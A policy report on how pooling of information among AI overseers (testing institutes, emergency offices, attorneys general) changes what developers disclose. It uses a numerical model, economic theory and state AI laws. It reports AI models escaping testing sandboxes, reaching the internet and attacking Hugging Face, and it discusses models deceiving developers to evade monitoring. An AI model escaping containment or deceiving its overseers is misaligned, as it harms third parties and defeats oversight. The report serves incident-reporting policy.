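# How information sharing among overseers changes what AI developers disclose

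## What AI developers tell overseers, and how the information travels

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind learn things about their own systems that matter to people outside the company. For example, a test may show that a new model can break into well-defended computer networks, or an experiment may get out of control and nearly hurt someone. Governments, testing institutes and independent researchers want to know about such findings, and a few recent laws require developers to report the most serious ones. Developers also share some information voluntarily.

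An overseer is any body that receives safety information about a developer in order to check on it. An enforcer is an overseer that can also act against the developer, for instance by fining it, suing it or banning a release. Overseers share information with one another, so a finding that a developer confides to a testing institute can reach a prosecutor. Developers know this, and it may change what they disclose. People who have studied reporting systems disagree about whether such sharing increases or reduces disclosure.

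### What there is to disclose

The clearest case is an incident that harms outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models found an unknown flaw in the service they used to download approved programs, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that they were looking for material that would raise their test scores.

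Most incidents cause no harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate from health care that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The ratio for AI is unknown, but there are hints that it is high. The day before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment, which had escaped its sandbox (the isolated computing environment in which developers run risky experiments). By late September, according to an Axios story that Parekh (2026) quoted in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour.

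Developers may have information worth disclosing even when no incident has occurred. A developer may discover a dangerous capability during testing, such as skill at cyberattacks or at helping someone make a biological weapon. It may also find a flaw in its safeguards, such as a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Such flaws often affect more than one company's models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, notes that a jailbreak that works on one language model often works on many others.

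Overseers could find out some of this themselves, since researchers can probe released models and victims notice attacks. But most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what the developers released, as Bommasani and Singer's group observed. Hugging Face, for example, spotted an unusually automated attack and went to the local police without knowing whose models were behind it. It announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI named its own models five days later. OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026.

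So the victim and the developer each had part of the information. A near miss inside a company has no victim, so the developer has all of the information, provided that its own monitoring caught the event. The monitoring may not catch it, because an OpenAI employee told Booth that models undergoing evaluation run on a system that the company does not monitor by default.

### Who receives the information

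Regulators and public prosecutors are the enforcers. California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks *SB 53*, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. But enforcers don't need an AI statute to use what they learn about an AI company. The November suit against OpenAI, for example, relies on older, more general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

Emergency agencies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services, receive reports so that someone can act quickly if the public is in danger. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert law enforcement if the threat is imminent. The office cannot fine anyone, because the law leaves penalties to the Attorney General. But the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even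 stronger* (2026) proposes letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If legislators gave that power to the Office of Emergency Services, the office would enforce the law as well as receive reports.

Government testing institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models for dangerous capabilities. One proposed framework would have CAISI evaluate models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that CAISI could not block a release under this framework, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Evaluators outside government do similar work. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for deception and scheming.

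CAISI, Apollo and, for now, California's emergency office are overseers but not enforcers. Any of them might still pass what it learns to a body that can punish developers. This is called an onward transfer.

### Duties to report, and what developers add

A mandatory report is one that a law, regulation or order requires the developer to make. The California, New York and Illinois statutes compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) all require reports of "critical safety incidents", which each law defines. A voluntary disclosure is anything a developer tells an overseer without a legal duty to do so.

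OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily. According to Booth's summary, the California and New York laws cover only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI went further in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will investigate and publish cases of models behaving in ways it did not intend, and the company released six such reports covering the previous six months. Six is a small number compared with tens of thousands of episodes. Many of those may prove trivial, but OpenAI decides which ones the public reads about. Other companies have promised less. A company-by-company review by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind, though the company's safety policy addresses notifying governments.

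Developers also have choices within mandatory reporting. They judge whether an event qualifies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which compares the EU's AI Act with the California law, identifies patterns in their design that could leave incidents systematically under-detected where developers are responsible for reporting them. Developers also decide how much to write. *SB 53* requires large developers to submit "summaries" of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, and a summary can be more or less detailed. Detail beyond what the law requires counts as voluntary disclosure, even in a mandatory report.

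Companies have used this kind of latitude in older reporting laws to withhold information. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the intruders had also taken the encryption key. Carmakers facing vague federal rules on safety defects gave regulators misleading and confusing answers and denied that the problems concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the defect in question. A developer worried about who else might see its report could therefore comply with the law and still disclose very little.

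### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A brief it issued in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates three activities that people often run together:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It flows in all directions, its purpose is learning and prevention, and it depends heavily on trust.
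- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It usually flows one way, from company to government, and it serves oversight.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it in real time. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff do most of it, with outside help where they need it.

In the Hugging Face case, stopping the models and tracing their route counted as response. Notifying the state would have counted as reporting, and telling rival developers that the models had got out through a download service would have counted as sharing.

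The Forum wants companies to share near misses mainly through voluntary channels. It argues that a broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with minor cases and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. The worry is reasonable, and Wei and Heim also warn against setting thresholds so low that there are too many reports to handle. But the Forum represents the companies that would bear the duty, and voluntary sharing lets those companies choose which near misses anyone hears about. The three activities also have different purposes, but information disclosed for one can be used for another. An engineer's candid account of a near miss, offered so that others can learn from it, would be just as useful to a prosecutor.

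### Three ways of pooling what overseers know

Pooled oversight is any arrangement in which several overseers see what a developer told one of them. It takes three main forms. Suppose a developer's staff find that a model under test got past the filter meant to keep it offline. They stop it before it does anything and tell a government testing institute.

In a **referral**, the institute sends the case to a second body for possible action. Here, an official at the institute might recall that the company had publicly promised constant supervision of such tests and forward the file to the attorney general. Referral can also be routine. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes a single report of an incident, such as a railway accident or a chemical spill, and routes it to the responsible agency.

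With a **shared database**, the institute records the finding where other overseers can look it up, so no official has to decide to pass it on. A year later, the attorney general's staff might come across the entry while looking into something else and see that it resembles four others from the same company. Such databases exist for dams. One American directory combines material from several federal programmes, engineers and private collections.

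In a **joint forum**, the developer describes the finding at a meeting of officials and, often, rival companies. Everyone hears it at once and can ask questions, and a competitor can check its own filter the same day. An example from cybersecurity is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which the US government and industry exchange information about threats.

The forms of sharing differ in how well the developer can predict who will get its information. At a forum, it can see who is in the room before it speaks. With a database, it may know who has access today but not who will search the entries in two years, or for what. With a referral, someone else decides whether to pass the information on after the developer has already disclosed it.

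### Will developers say more, or less?

Some expect that pooling information among overseers will lead developers to disclose more. A developer that stays silent about an event relies on nobody else exposing it, and each additional source an overseer can consult makes exposure more likely. Separate overseers may each accept an account with little detail, but overseers who compare the accounts they receive can see where they differ. Aviation records show how reports from different sources can overlap. In the US records of aircraft striking wildlife that Wei and Heim discuss, air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7% that had come from other sources. Pooling could also make disclosure easier. US federal agencies have at least 45 separate requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, and a company that could file once would have less reason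 to delay.

Bommasani and colleagues call it "crucial" to share reports with agencies that have authority and expertise in the relevant field. They argue mainly that government would handle harms better, which could be true even if developers disclosed no more than before. The same caution applies to a finding that Wei and Heim cite from cybersecurity, where compulsory reporting of incidents to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. That is good evidence that reporting to an enforcer can protect consumers, but it does not measure how candid the reports were.

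The opposing expectation is that developers will disclose less when overseers pool information, because each extra recipient makes it more likely that their words will be used as evidence against them. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The Frontier Model Forum predicts that if taking part in a sharing forum exposes companies to reporting duties, they "will rationally limit what they share".

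The Forum has an obvious interest in that prediction, but other sources support it. Wei and Heim, who worked at the research institute RAND and studied nine safety-critical industries, found that reporting systems rarely try to serve both learning and punishment, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from use in court, though stated intentions are weak evidence of behaviour. Perhaps more troubling, they observe that firms afraid of litigation may keep fewer records to begin with, which would leave overseers with less information to obtain from any source.

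Lawmakers have several ways to make candour less risky. A public-records exemption, such as the one *SB 53* gives to incident reports, keeps a report from people who request government documents, but does not by itself limit what agencies do with it. A use restriction lets a body receive information but bars certain uses, such as relying on it in a penalty case. A safe harbour is a promise that someone who discloses under stated conditions will face no penalty, or a smaller one.

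How information sharing among overseers affects disclosure depends largely on how likely they are to learn of an event some other way. If a victim has already called the police, a developer gains little by keeping quiet, and sharing probably gives it more reason to report early. But if only five employees know about a near miss and there is no outside evidence of it, the developer is unlikely to be found out, and the risk that its report will be referred to another overseer matters more.

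Direct measurements on AI developers are scarce because the state laws are new and their thresholds exclude most incidents. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, still list getting the government enough information about serious incidents as a task to be done. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from fields with longer records, including aviation, banking, cybersecurity, nuclear power, cartel enforcement and whistleblowing, and it must be applied to AI with care. Wei and Heim point out that some of aviation's voluntary programmes run in partnership with labour unions, which AI companies almost entirely lack, and that competition between AI developers may discourage openness. A pilot reporting a mistake also decides alone whether to trust the reporting system, whereas an AI company's lawyers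 will usually review a report before it is sent.

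## A developer's decision to disclose when the report may be passed on

A lawyer reviewing a draft report for an AI company has to compare the expected harm to the company from sending the report with the expected harm from saying nothing. A simple numerical model makes the comparison explicit. This reference constructed the model as an illustration and invented its numbers, but the model's parts come from economic work on law enforcement and communication.

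### A model of the choice

Suppose an AI model escapes its sandbox during a test and staff stop it before it does any damage. No law requires the developer to report this, so it can choose whether to tell overseer A, say a testing institute.

If a developer doesn't disclose an event, others may still learn of it from an employee, a victim or another company's logs. If p is the probability of that and F is the resulting penalty, including fines, lawsuits and lost trust, then the expected penalty for staying silent is pF.

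If the developer tells A, it bears the cost of A's own response, such as extra questions or a delayed release. Call this r. There is also a chance, q, that A passes the report to an enforcer, which then imposes a cost, s. Against these costs stands the benefit of telling, b, which might be A's help in fixing the flaw. Disclosure therefore costs r + qs − b, and the developer discloses if

r + qs − b < pF

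The model assumes that only silent developers pay F. In practice, an enforcer might hear of the event from someone else even after the developer has told A, though a developer that came forward will usually fare better than one that hid the event.

Pooled oversight raises both q, the probability of referral, and p, the probability of exposure. It favours disclosure only if the rise in p times F exceeds the rise in q times s.

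Let F = 100, r = 4 and b = 2, and suppose an enforcer that gets the report imposes a cost of 40.

| Arrangement | p | q | s | Cost of disclosure | Cost of silence | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate overseers | 0.10 | 0.1 | 40 | 6 | 10 | Discloses |
| Pooled oversight | 0.15 | 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 15 | Stays silent |
| Pooled oversight with a use restriction | 0.15 | 0.6 | 10 | 8 | 15 | Discloses |

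With separate overseers, the cost of disclosure is 4 + (0.1 × 40) − 2 = 6, and the cost of silence is 10, so the developer discloses. Pooling raises the cost of disclosure to 26 and the cost of silence to 15, so the developer stops reporting. If a use restriction then cuts s from 40 to 10, the cost of disclosure falls to 8 and the developer discloses again. A weaker restriction would also work, because under pooling this developer discloses whenever s is below about 22.

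The developer acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. In the pooled case with s at 40, it would still disclose if it thought the chance of a referral was below about a third. An institute that rarely refers cases but never says so could therefore never receive some reports that it would not have passed on.

### Which disclosures pooling puts at risk

How much pooling raises p depends on what outsiders already know. Suppose that in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which the victim had already reported to the police, p is 0.3 when the police, the victim and the regulators work separately and 0.6 when they share information. The developer's loss from silence rises from 30 to 60, while its loss from disclosure rises only from 6 to 26. The developer would have disclosed even without pooling, and pooling gives it more reason to.

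If a near miss left no trace outside the company, overseers have nothing to combine, so p stays at zero however closely they cooperate. The developer then discloses only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Suppose the institute's help is worth 10 to it rather than 2. With separate overseers, the developer's net loss from disclosing is 4 + 4 − 10 = −2, a small gain, so it discloses. With pooling, it would have a net loss of 18. The same reasoning applies to dangerous capabilities in unreleased models, because outsiders cannot test a model they cannot access.

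The model therefore mainly predicts that pooling discourages disclosure most when nobody would ever discover that the developer had stayed silent, and least when outsiders already know part of what happened. Pooling does not affect some hidden events, because their developers did not want to report them under any arrangement. It puts at risk the reports that developers make to get advice or to warn others, which are often the only way an overseer could learn of the event.

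### Why offenders report themselves

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives a standard model of when people confess. An authority examines people at random and fines those who have done harm, but offers a smaller, fixed fine to anyone who comes forward. An offender comes forward if the fixed fine is no greater than the full fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The developer's condition reduces to almost the same rule if q and b are zero.

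Kaplow and Shavell show that offering a lower fine to those who confess can save public money without weakening deterrence. Suppose the full fine is 100 and the authority catches one offender in ten. A person considering the harmful act faces an expected fine of 10. If the authority charges 10 to those who confess, the expected fine is unchanged, so the same people commit the act, but the authority no longer has to investigate those who have confessed. People who dislike risk also gain, since they pay a known sum instead of risking a fine of 100.

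The discount has to be bigger when detection is less likely. If the full fine is 100, someone with a 90% chance of getting caught will accept a fine of 90 for confessing, but someone with a 1% chance will pay no more than 1. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that a confession deserves a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have gathered a lot. A developer that alone knows about a near miss will therefore report it only if it loses almost nothing in total by doing so, or gets something in return.

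Real offenders often stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small. Some offenders underestimate the risk of being caught or don't realise that they have broken a rule, and others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. AI developers will often be in this last group, because they know better than any overseer what their logs contain and who has seen them.

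However, the model has only one authority, which keeps its promise that anyone who reports will pay the fixed fine, r, and face no further penalty. A testing institute cannot make that promise on behalf of a state attorney general. If it passes the report on, the developer can still face further penalties after paying r. Leniency programmes for cartels face a similar problem when several countries can punish the same offence.

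### One message, two audiences

A second enforcer affects both whether a developer speaks and what it wants to say. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a speaker who knows something that two listeners do not, and who cares about the action each listener takes after hearing the message. The talk is "cheap" because lying carries no direct penalty and nobody can verify a claim. Listeners therefore believe the speaker only if the speaker has nothing to gain by lying.

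A developer whose safeguard has either held or failed may gain or lose when a listener believes the truth rather than the opposite. With a testing institute, it might gain 5 in both cases, because the institute's advice is useless if based on false information, so the developer is honest with the institute in private. With a prosecutor, it might gain 3 if the safeguard held but lose 8 if the safeguard failed, because the truth would expose the developer to a lawsuit. Alone with the prosecutor, the developer would always say that the safeguard held, so the prosecutor would learn nothing from the claim.

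If the institute and the prosecutor hear the same statement, the developer's gains add up to 8 if the safeguard held and −3 if it failed. The developer would now lie about a failure, so the institute can no longer believe it either. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. But suppose the developer loses only 3 with the prosecutor over a failure. The sum is then 5 − 3 = 2, and the developer tells both of them the truth. The prosecutor learns something it could never have learned alone, because the developer stays honest to get the institute's help. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. A joint audience can therefore make the developer more or less honest, depending on how much damage the second listener can do.

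Addressing two listeners together can even make a speaker credible when neither listener would believe a private claim. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high rating for its bonds and low wage demands from its union. The firm is tempted to exaggerate its profits to the rating agency and understate them to the union. When it has to tell both the same thing, these opposing incentives may cancel out. AI developers have a similar conflict if they want investors to think their models are powerful and regulators to think they are harmless.

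In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener privately will also be honest with both together. That result depends on the speaker having only two possible facts to report. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, added a third and found cases in which the speaker can convey information privately but cannot make a credible public statement. A developer that speaks frankly to two overseers in separate meetings might therefore tell them nothing useful in a joint one.

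Actions too can become uninformative when a second audience sees them. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, analysed a firm that raises money through a contract that a competitor can also see. A firm with good prospects would like to reveal them to investors, but doing so may also attract the competitor. They found that in many cases the only reasonable outcomes are those where firms with good and bad prospects choose the same contract, so neither investors nor the competitor can tell them apart.

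Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had people play games of this kind in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding a second listener changes what the sender communicates to the first. Their subjects had no lawyers and no company to protect, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be among AI developers.

A developer that lies to an overseer also usually risks being caught or punished, because an institute can ask for logs and lying to officials can be an offence. So the practical choice for a developer with something to hide is often between disclosing it and saying nothing.

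### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have long argued that, under some conditions, a company gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers draw conclusions from its silence. Sanford Grossman set out the argument in 1981 for sellers who all know the quality of their own products and can prove it. Buyers assume that a silent seller's product is of average quality among those of the silent sellers. The best sellers in that group then do better by revealing their quality, which lowers the average for those who remain. The next best reveal theirs for the same reason, and this continues until only the worst seller has any reason to stay silent.

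If overseers could infer bad news from a company's silence, they would hardly need reporting laws. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, explain why this inference fails when some companies do not know how risky their products are. A company with bad news can then stay silent, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that has no information to disclose.

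A simplified example shows how much this uncertainty protects silent companies. Suppose that risk is spread evenly between 0 and 100, that half of all companies know their own risk, and that outsiders cannot tell which half. Outsiders will then assign a silent company a risk of about 59. Silence carries a penalty, since the overall average is 50, but the companies that know their risk is above 59, about 41% of those that know their risk, still prefer to stay silent. If nine in ten companies know their risk, the share of them that stays silent falls to about 24%. If all companies know, every company's risk is revealed, as in Grossman's argument.

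AI developers can often stay silent without revealing that they are hiding something. An institute that has heard nothing from a company cannot tell whether there was no near miss, whether the company's monitoring failed to catch one, or whether the company caught one and hid it. OpenAI says that it missed even the attack on Hugging Face. Overseers could infer more from silence if they knew which tests and monitoring a developer runs. Sharing information among overseers can help a little, since an institute that knows a company ran a certain test can tell a regulator who has not seen the results.

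### The incentive not to test

A company can also avoid having bad news to report by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell built their model to examine this possibility. In it, each firm decides whether to pay for a test that would reveal how much harm its product does. Consumers then decide whether to buy, based on what the firm does or doesn't tell them.

When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. A legal duty to disclose removes that choice, which makes the test worth less to the firm, so fewer firms pay for it. The duty also reduces the pressure from consumers to test. Under voluntary disclosure, consumers suspect a firm that says nothing, so an untested firm sells less and has more reason to get a result it can show. Under a duty to disclose, they infer that a silent firm has not tested and judge its product to be of average risk.

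Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off. Mandatory disclosure reveals bad results that firms would otherwise hide, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to test more, which gives consumers more good results to act on. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

Pooled oversight should strengthen the incentive not to test, because a developer loses more by disclosing a bad result. If the developer from the earlier example, with F = 100, must report whatever it finds, it may skip an optional test that has a 20% chance of a bad result. Apart from any trouble with overseers, the test is worth 4 to the developer. With separate overseers, it would lose 6 by disclosing a bad result, so the expected loss is 1.2 and it runs the test. With pooled oversight, it would lose 26, so the expected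 loss is 5.2 and it skips the test. Neither the developer nor any overseer then learns of a flaw that the test would have revealed.

Regulators can respond by requiring tests, but they can only require the ones they think of, so this won't fully solve the problem. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test fire resistance but not whether the smoke is toxic. AI laws will have the same trouble with unfamiliar dangers, which a developer's own researchers are often best placed to find.

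The effect may also be weaker for AI than in the model. Developers test for capabilities partly because they sell them, and a company that tests how well its AI system writes software will learn something about how well it attacks software. The model also concerns harm to a firm's own customers, whereas many AI risks fall on people who are not customers. Its prediction is most plausible for tests with little commercial use, such as checking whether an AI system behaves differently when nobody is watching.

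### What companies told the public once the taxman knew

Researchers can't easily observe what a company would have said to a different audience. Two changes in US tax reporting came close to an experiment because they concerned similar information and differed mainly in who received it. In *IRS Attention*, Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues (2017) used these changes to study both the tax authority and the companies.

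The first change was a public disclosure rule known as FIN 48, issued in 2006 by the body that sets US accounting standards. It required companies to state in their financial reports how much extra tax they might owe if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited their riskier tax positions and disagreed with them. The rule was meant for investors, but the IRS could read the same reports. In the model's terms, anything a company told investors reached an enforcer with q close to 1.

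The second change came in 2010, when the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a form on which companies had to describe their uncertain tax positions privately to the agency. According to The Tax Adviser (2011), it applied at first to corporations with at least $100 million in assets. The IRS had proposed a threshold of $10 million, but after objections it phased the requirement in over five years.

To find out how the IRS reacted, Bozanic and colleagues obtained records of when and how often it downloaded companies' annual reports from EDGAR, the public database of company filings, between 2004 and 2014. An earlier version of the study, which Parker Poe (2014) summarised for clients, found that downloads fell sharply during the lunch hour, a sign that people were doing at least some of the reading. The IRS more often downloaded the reports of large, profitable companies with foreign business, and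 of companies that reported larger uncertain tax benefits.

The IRS downloaded companies' public reports more often after FIN 48 and less often after Schedule UTP. It evidently used the public reports as a source and needed them less once it had its own. After Schedule UTP, companies wrote significantly more about tax in their public reports and changed the content. Bozanic and colleagues interpret this as companies having less reason to hold back, because a fuller public account revealed less to an IRS that already had the information.

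The study has limits. The download records show only that someone at the IRS opened a report, so the researchers had to assume that the agency used it. FIN 48 and Schedule UTP do not require exactly the same information. The public notes got longer, but researchers disagree about whether they also became more informative. The study also measured only an increase in disclosure, which occurred when the IRS had less use for the information. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the researchers inferred from this that companies disclose less when they think the IRS has more use for the information.

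For AI, the result suggests that a duty to report to an enforcer can make a developer more open with everyone else. If a regulator already has the facts about an incident, the developer loses little by describing it to a testing institute or to rivals. The opposite arrangement, in which a developer voluntarily gives an institute information that the enforcer also sees, resembles the years between FIN 48 and Schedule UTP. But the benefit is limited to matters the duty covers. The state AI laws leave out most near misses, so an enforcer would still learn something from a voluntary report of one.

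Some companies may have stayed private to avoid giving the IRS the information that FIN 48 made public companies disclose. Yost (2021), in *Do Tax-Based Proprietary Costs Discourage Public Listing?*, found that firms that filed to go public just after FIN 48 tended to avoid tax less aggressively, which is consistent with more aggressive firms having stayed private. AI developers could similarly refuse to join voluntary testing agreements, which is easier than giving up a stock market listing.

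The download records also give rare evidence of q between two government agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, investigates companies confidentially but may share its files with other agencies that promise to protect them. *How Does the IRS Use Private Information from the SEC?* (Huang, 2025) examines formal investigations that closed between 2000 and 2017. IRS downloads of a company's filings rose after the SEC opened a case, mostly in the first six months, even when nobody had publicly disclosed the investigation. Companies whose filings drew more of these downloads were more likely to reach a tax settlement within two years, and paid more when they did.

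Huang infers that the SEC tells the IRS directly. Download records cannot rule out that both agencies instead reacted to the same warning signs in a company's accounts. But if the inference is right, agencies share confidential information often enough for it to show up in the statistics, and a company may be badly mistaken if it assumes a low q because an agency treats its files as confidential.

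### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single decision about one event, so it leaves out reputation, as Farrell and Gibbons do. Concern for reputation can lead a speaker to tell the truth against its short-term interest. If an AI developer has reported its own failures, overseers may believe it later when it says that a new model is safe, and the prospect of that trust adds to b. Concern for reputation can also discourage candour, because publicity about failures can frighten customers, which adds to the cost of disclosure.

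People within a company may also disagree about what to disclose. The engineer who stopped the model may insist on an honest report, and managers who refuse must consider whether that engineer will go to an outsider. Such employees raise p for events that would otherwise stay hidden.

Most developers will deal with the same overseers many times. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What but also When*, observe that the theory of voluntary disclosure concentrates on static models in which a company has a single piece of information, while real companies keep receiving more. Repeated dealings give an institute a reason to be careful with referrals. If it unexpectedly passes one report to a prosecutor, every developer that hears about it will revise its estimate of q, and the institute may lose many later reports. Repeated dealings also give developers a reason to disclose, since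 an institute that discovers a concealed failure can examine the next model more harshly.

A developer can also send a vague report, such as "a containment issue during testing, since resolved". Farrell and Gibbons describe a similar case, a model by the economist Jeremy Stein in which the US central bank's statements about future policy can be credible but never completely precise. Suppose that a vague report earns the developer no technical help (b = 0), prompts a few more questions (r = 5) and gives an enforcer less information to act on (s = 15). With separate overseers, the developer loses 6.5 by sending the vague report and 6 by sending a candid one, so it gives the full account. With pooled oversight, it loses 14 by being vague, 26 by being candid and 15 by staying silent. It therefore sends the vague report, and an overseer who only counted reports would notice no change.

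## What AI laws let one authority pass to another

In the model of a developer's choice, q is the chance that the first overseer passes a report to an enforcer. Statutes bound q because they can forbid a transfer, allow it or make it automatic. California's frontier AI law is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. President Trump ordered US federal agencies in June 2026 to design a voluntary arrangement. The state and EU laws all let a report reach an enforcer, and in Illinois and the EU an enforcer is among the first to read it.

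### Which events developers must report

The full California law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation. Its Illinois counterpart is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both define a critical safety incident in the same words, which cover four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result.
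- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which Booth gave as the threshold, are part of the definition of a catastrophic risk and do not apply to every incident. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if a single person were injured. If a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the developer would have to report it even if no one were harmed, so the laws cover one kind of near miss. But the developer decides whether the deception showed such a risk, and it may find reasons to conclude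 that it did not.

The required report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved a model in internal use. A company could meet these requirements in half a page, and anything more it discloses is voluntary.

Developers may also learn most of what matters after they have filed. The cause of an incident, which other developers would most like to know, may take weeks to establish. All three states let a developer amend its report when it discovers more but do not require it to, and no state duty clearly compels it to report a cause it finds later.

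### Where a report can go in each state

In California, a developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Section 22757.13 lets the office or the Attorney General send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They may send reports from employees to the same recipients. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

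The section does not explain how the Attorney General would get a developer's report. Developers file with the emergency office, and no clause requires that office to forward reports. But legislators presumably expected the Attorney General to have some incident reports, since they allowed the Attorney General to pass them on, and the Attorney General's department is an obvious candidate for an "appropriate" agency. In California, therefore, q depends mostly on the judgement of a few officials in the emergency office.

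Usually every three months, large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". These summaries are not on the list of documents that officials may transmit, which suggests that the legislature meant them to stay with the office. But it did not expressly forbid a transfer, or specify that the staff who need to know must work for the emergency office.

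New York gives officials more freedom to share reports than California does. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't limited to New York or even the United States. The office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. It may take trade secrets and cybersecurity into account, whereas California's officials must.

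Illinois removes the need for a referral by requiring a developer to report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief. Either can then send the report to the same kinds of recipient as in California, after considering the same risks. This provision began as a Senate amendment and remained in the enacted law. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026).

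In Illinois, the internal-use summaries go to the emergency agency. The rule restricting access to them applies to both the agency's staff and the Attorney General's, so the legislature evidently expected both offices to have copies.

The table compares the three states with the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which a later part of this section explains.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
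|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
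| Who may get it next | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Any other governmental entity | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | National authorities; foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| What the sender must weigh | Trade secrets, public safety, developer's cybersecurity, national security | Factors such as severity and continuing risk; whether to send it to the attorney general | Same as California | Duty to protect trade secrets, security and legal proceedings |
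| Public-records exemption | Yes | Yes, also for copies sent to other bodies | Yes | General confidentiality duty instead |
| Restriction on use in enforcement | None | None in section 1422 | None | None in Article 78 |

None of the three states tells officials to consider whether passing on a report will make developers less forthcoming next time. New York's list of factors is open-ended, so its office could consider this. In California and Illinois, the listed risks concern harm from the information reaching people who shouldn't have it, and a state prosecutor doesn't obviously fall into that group.

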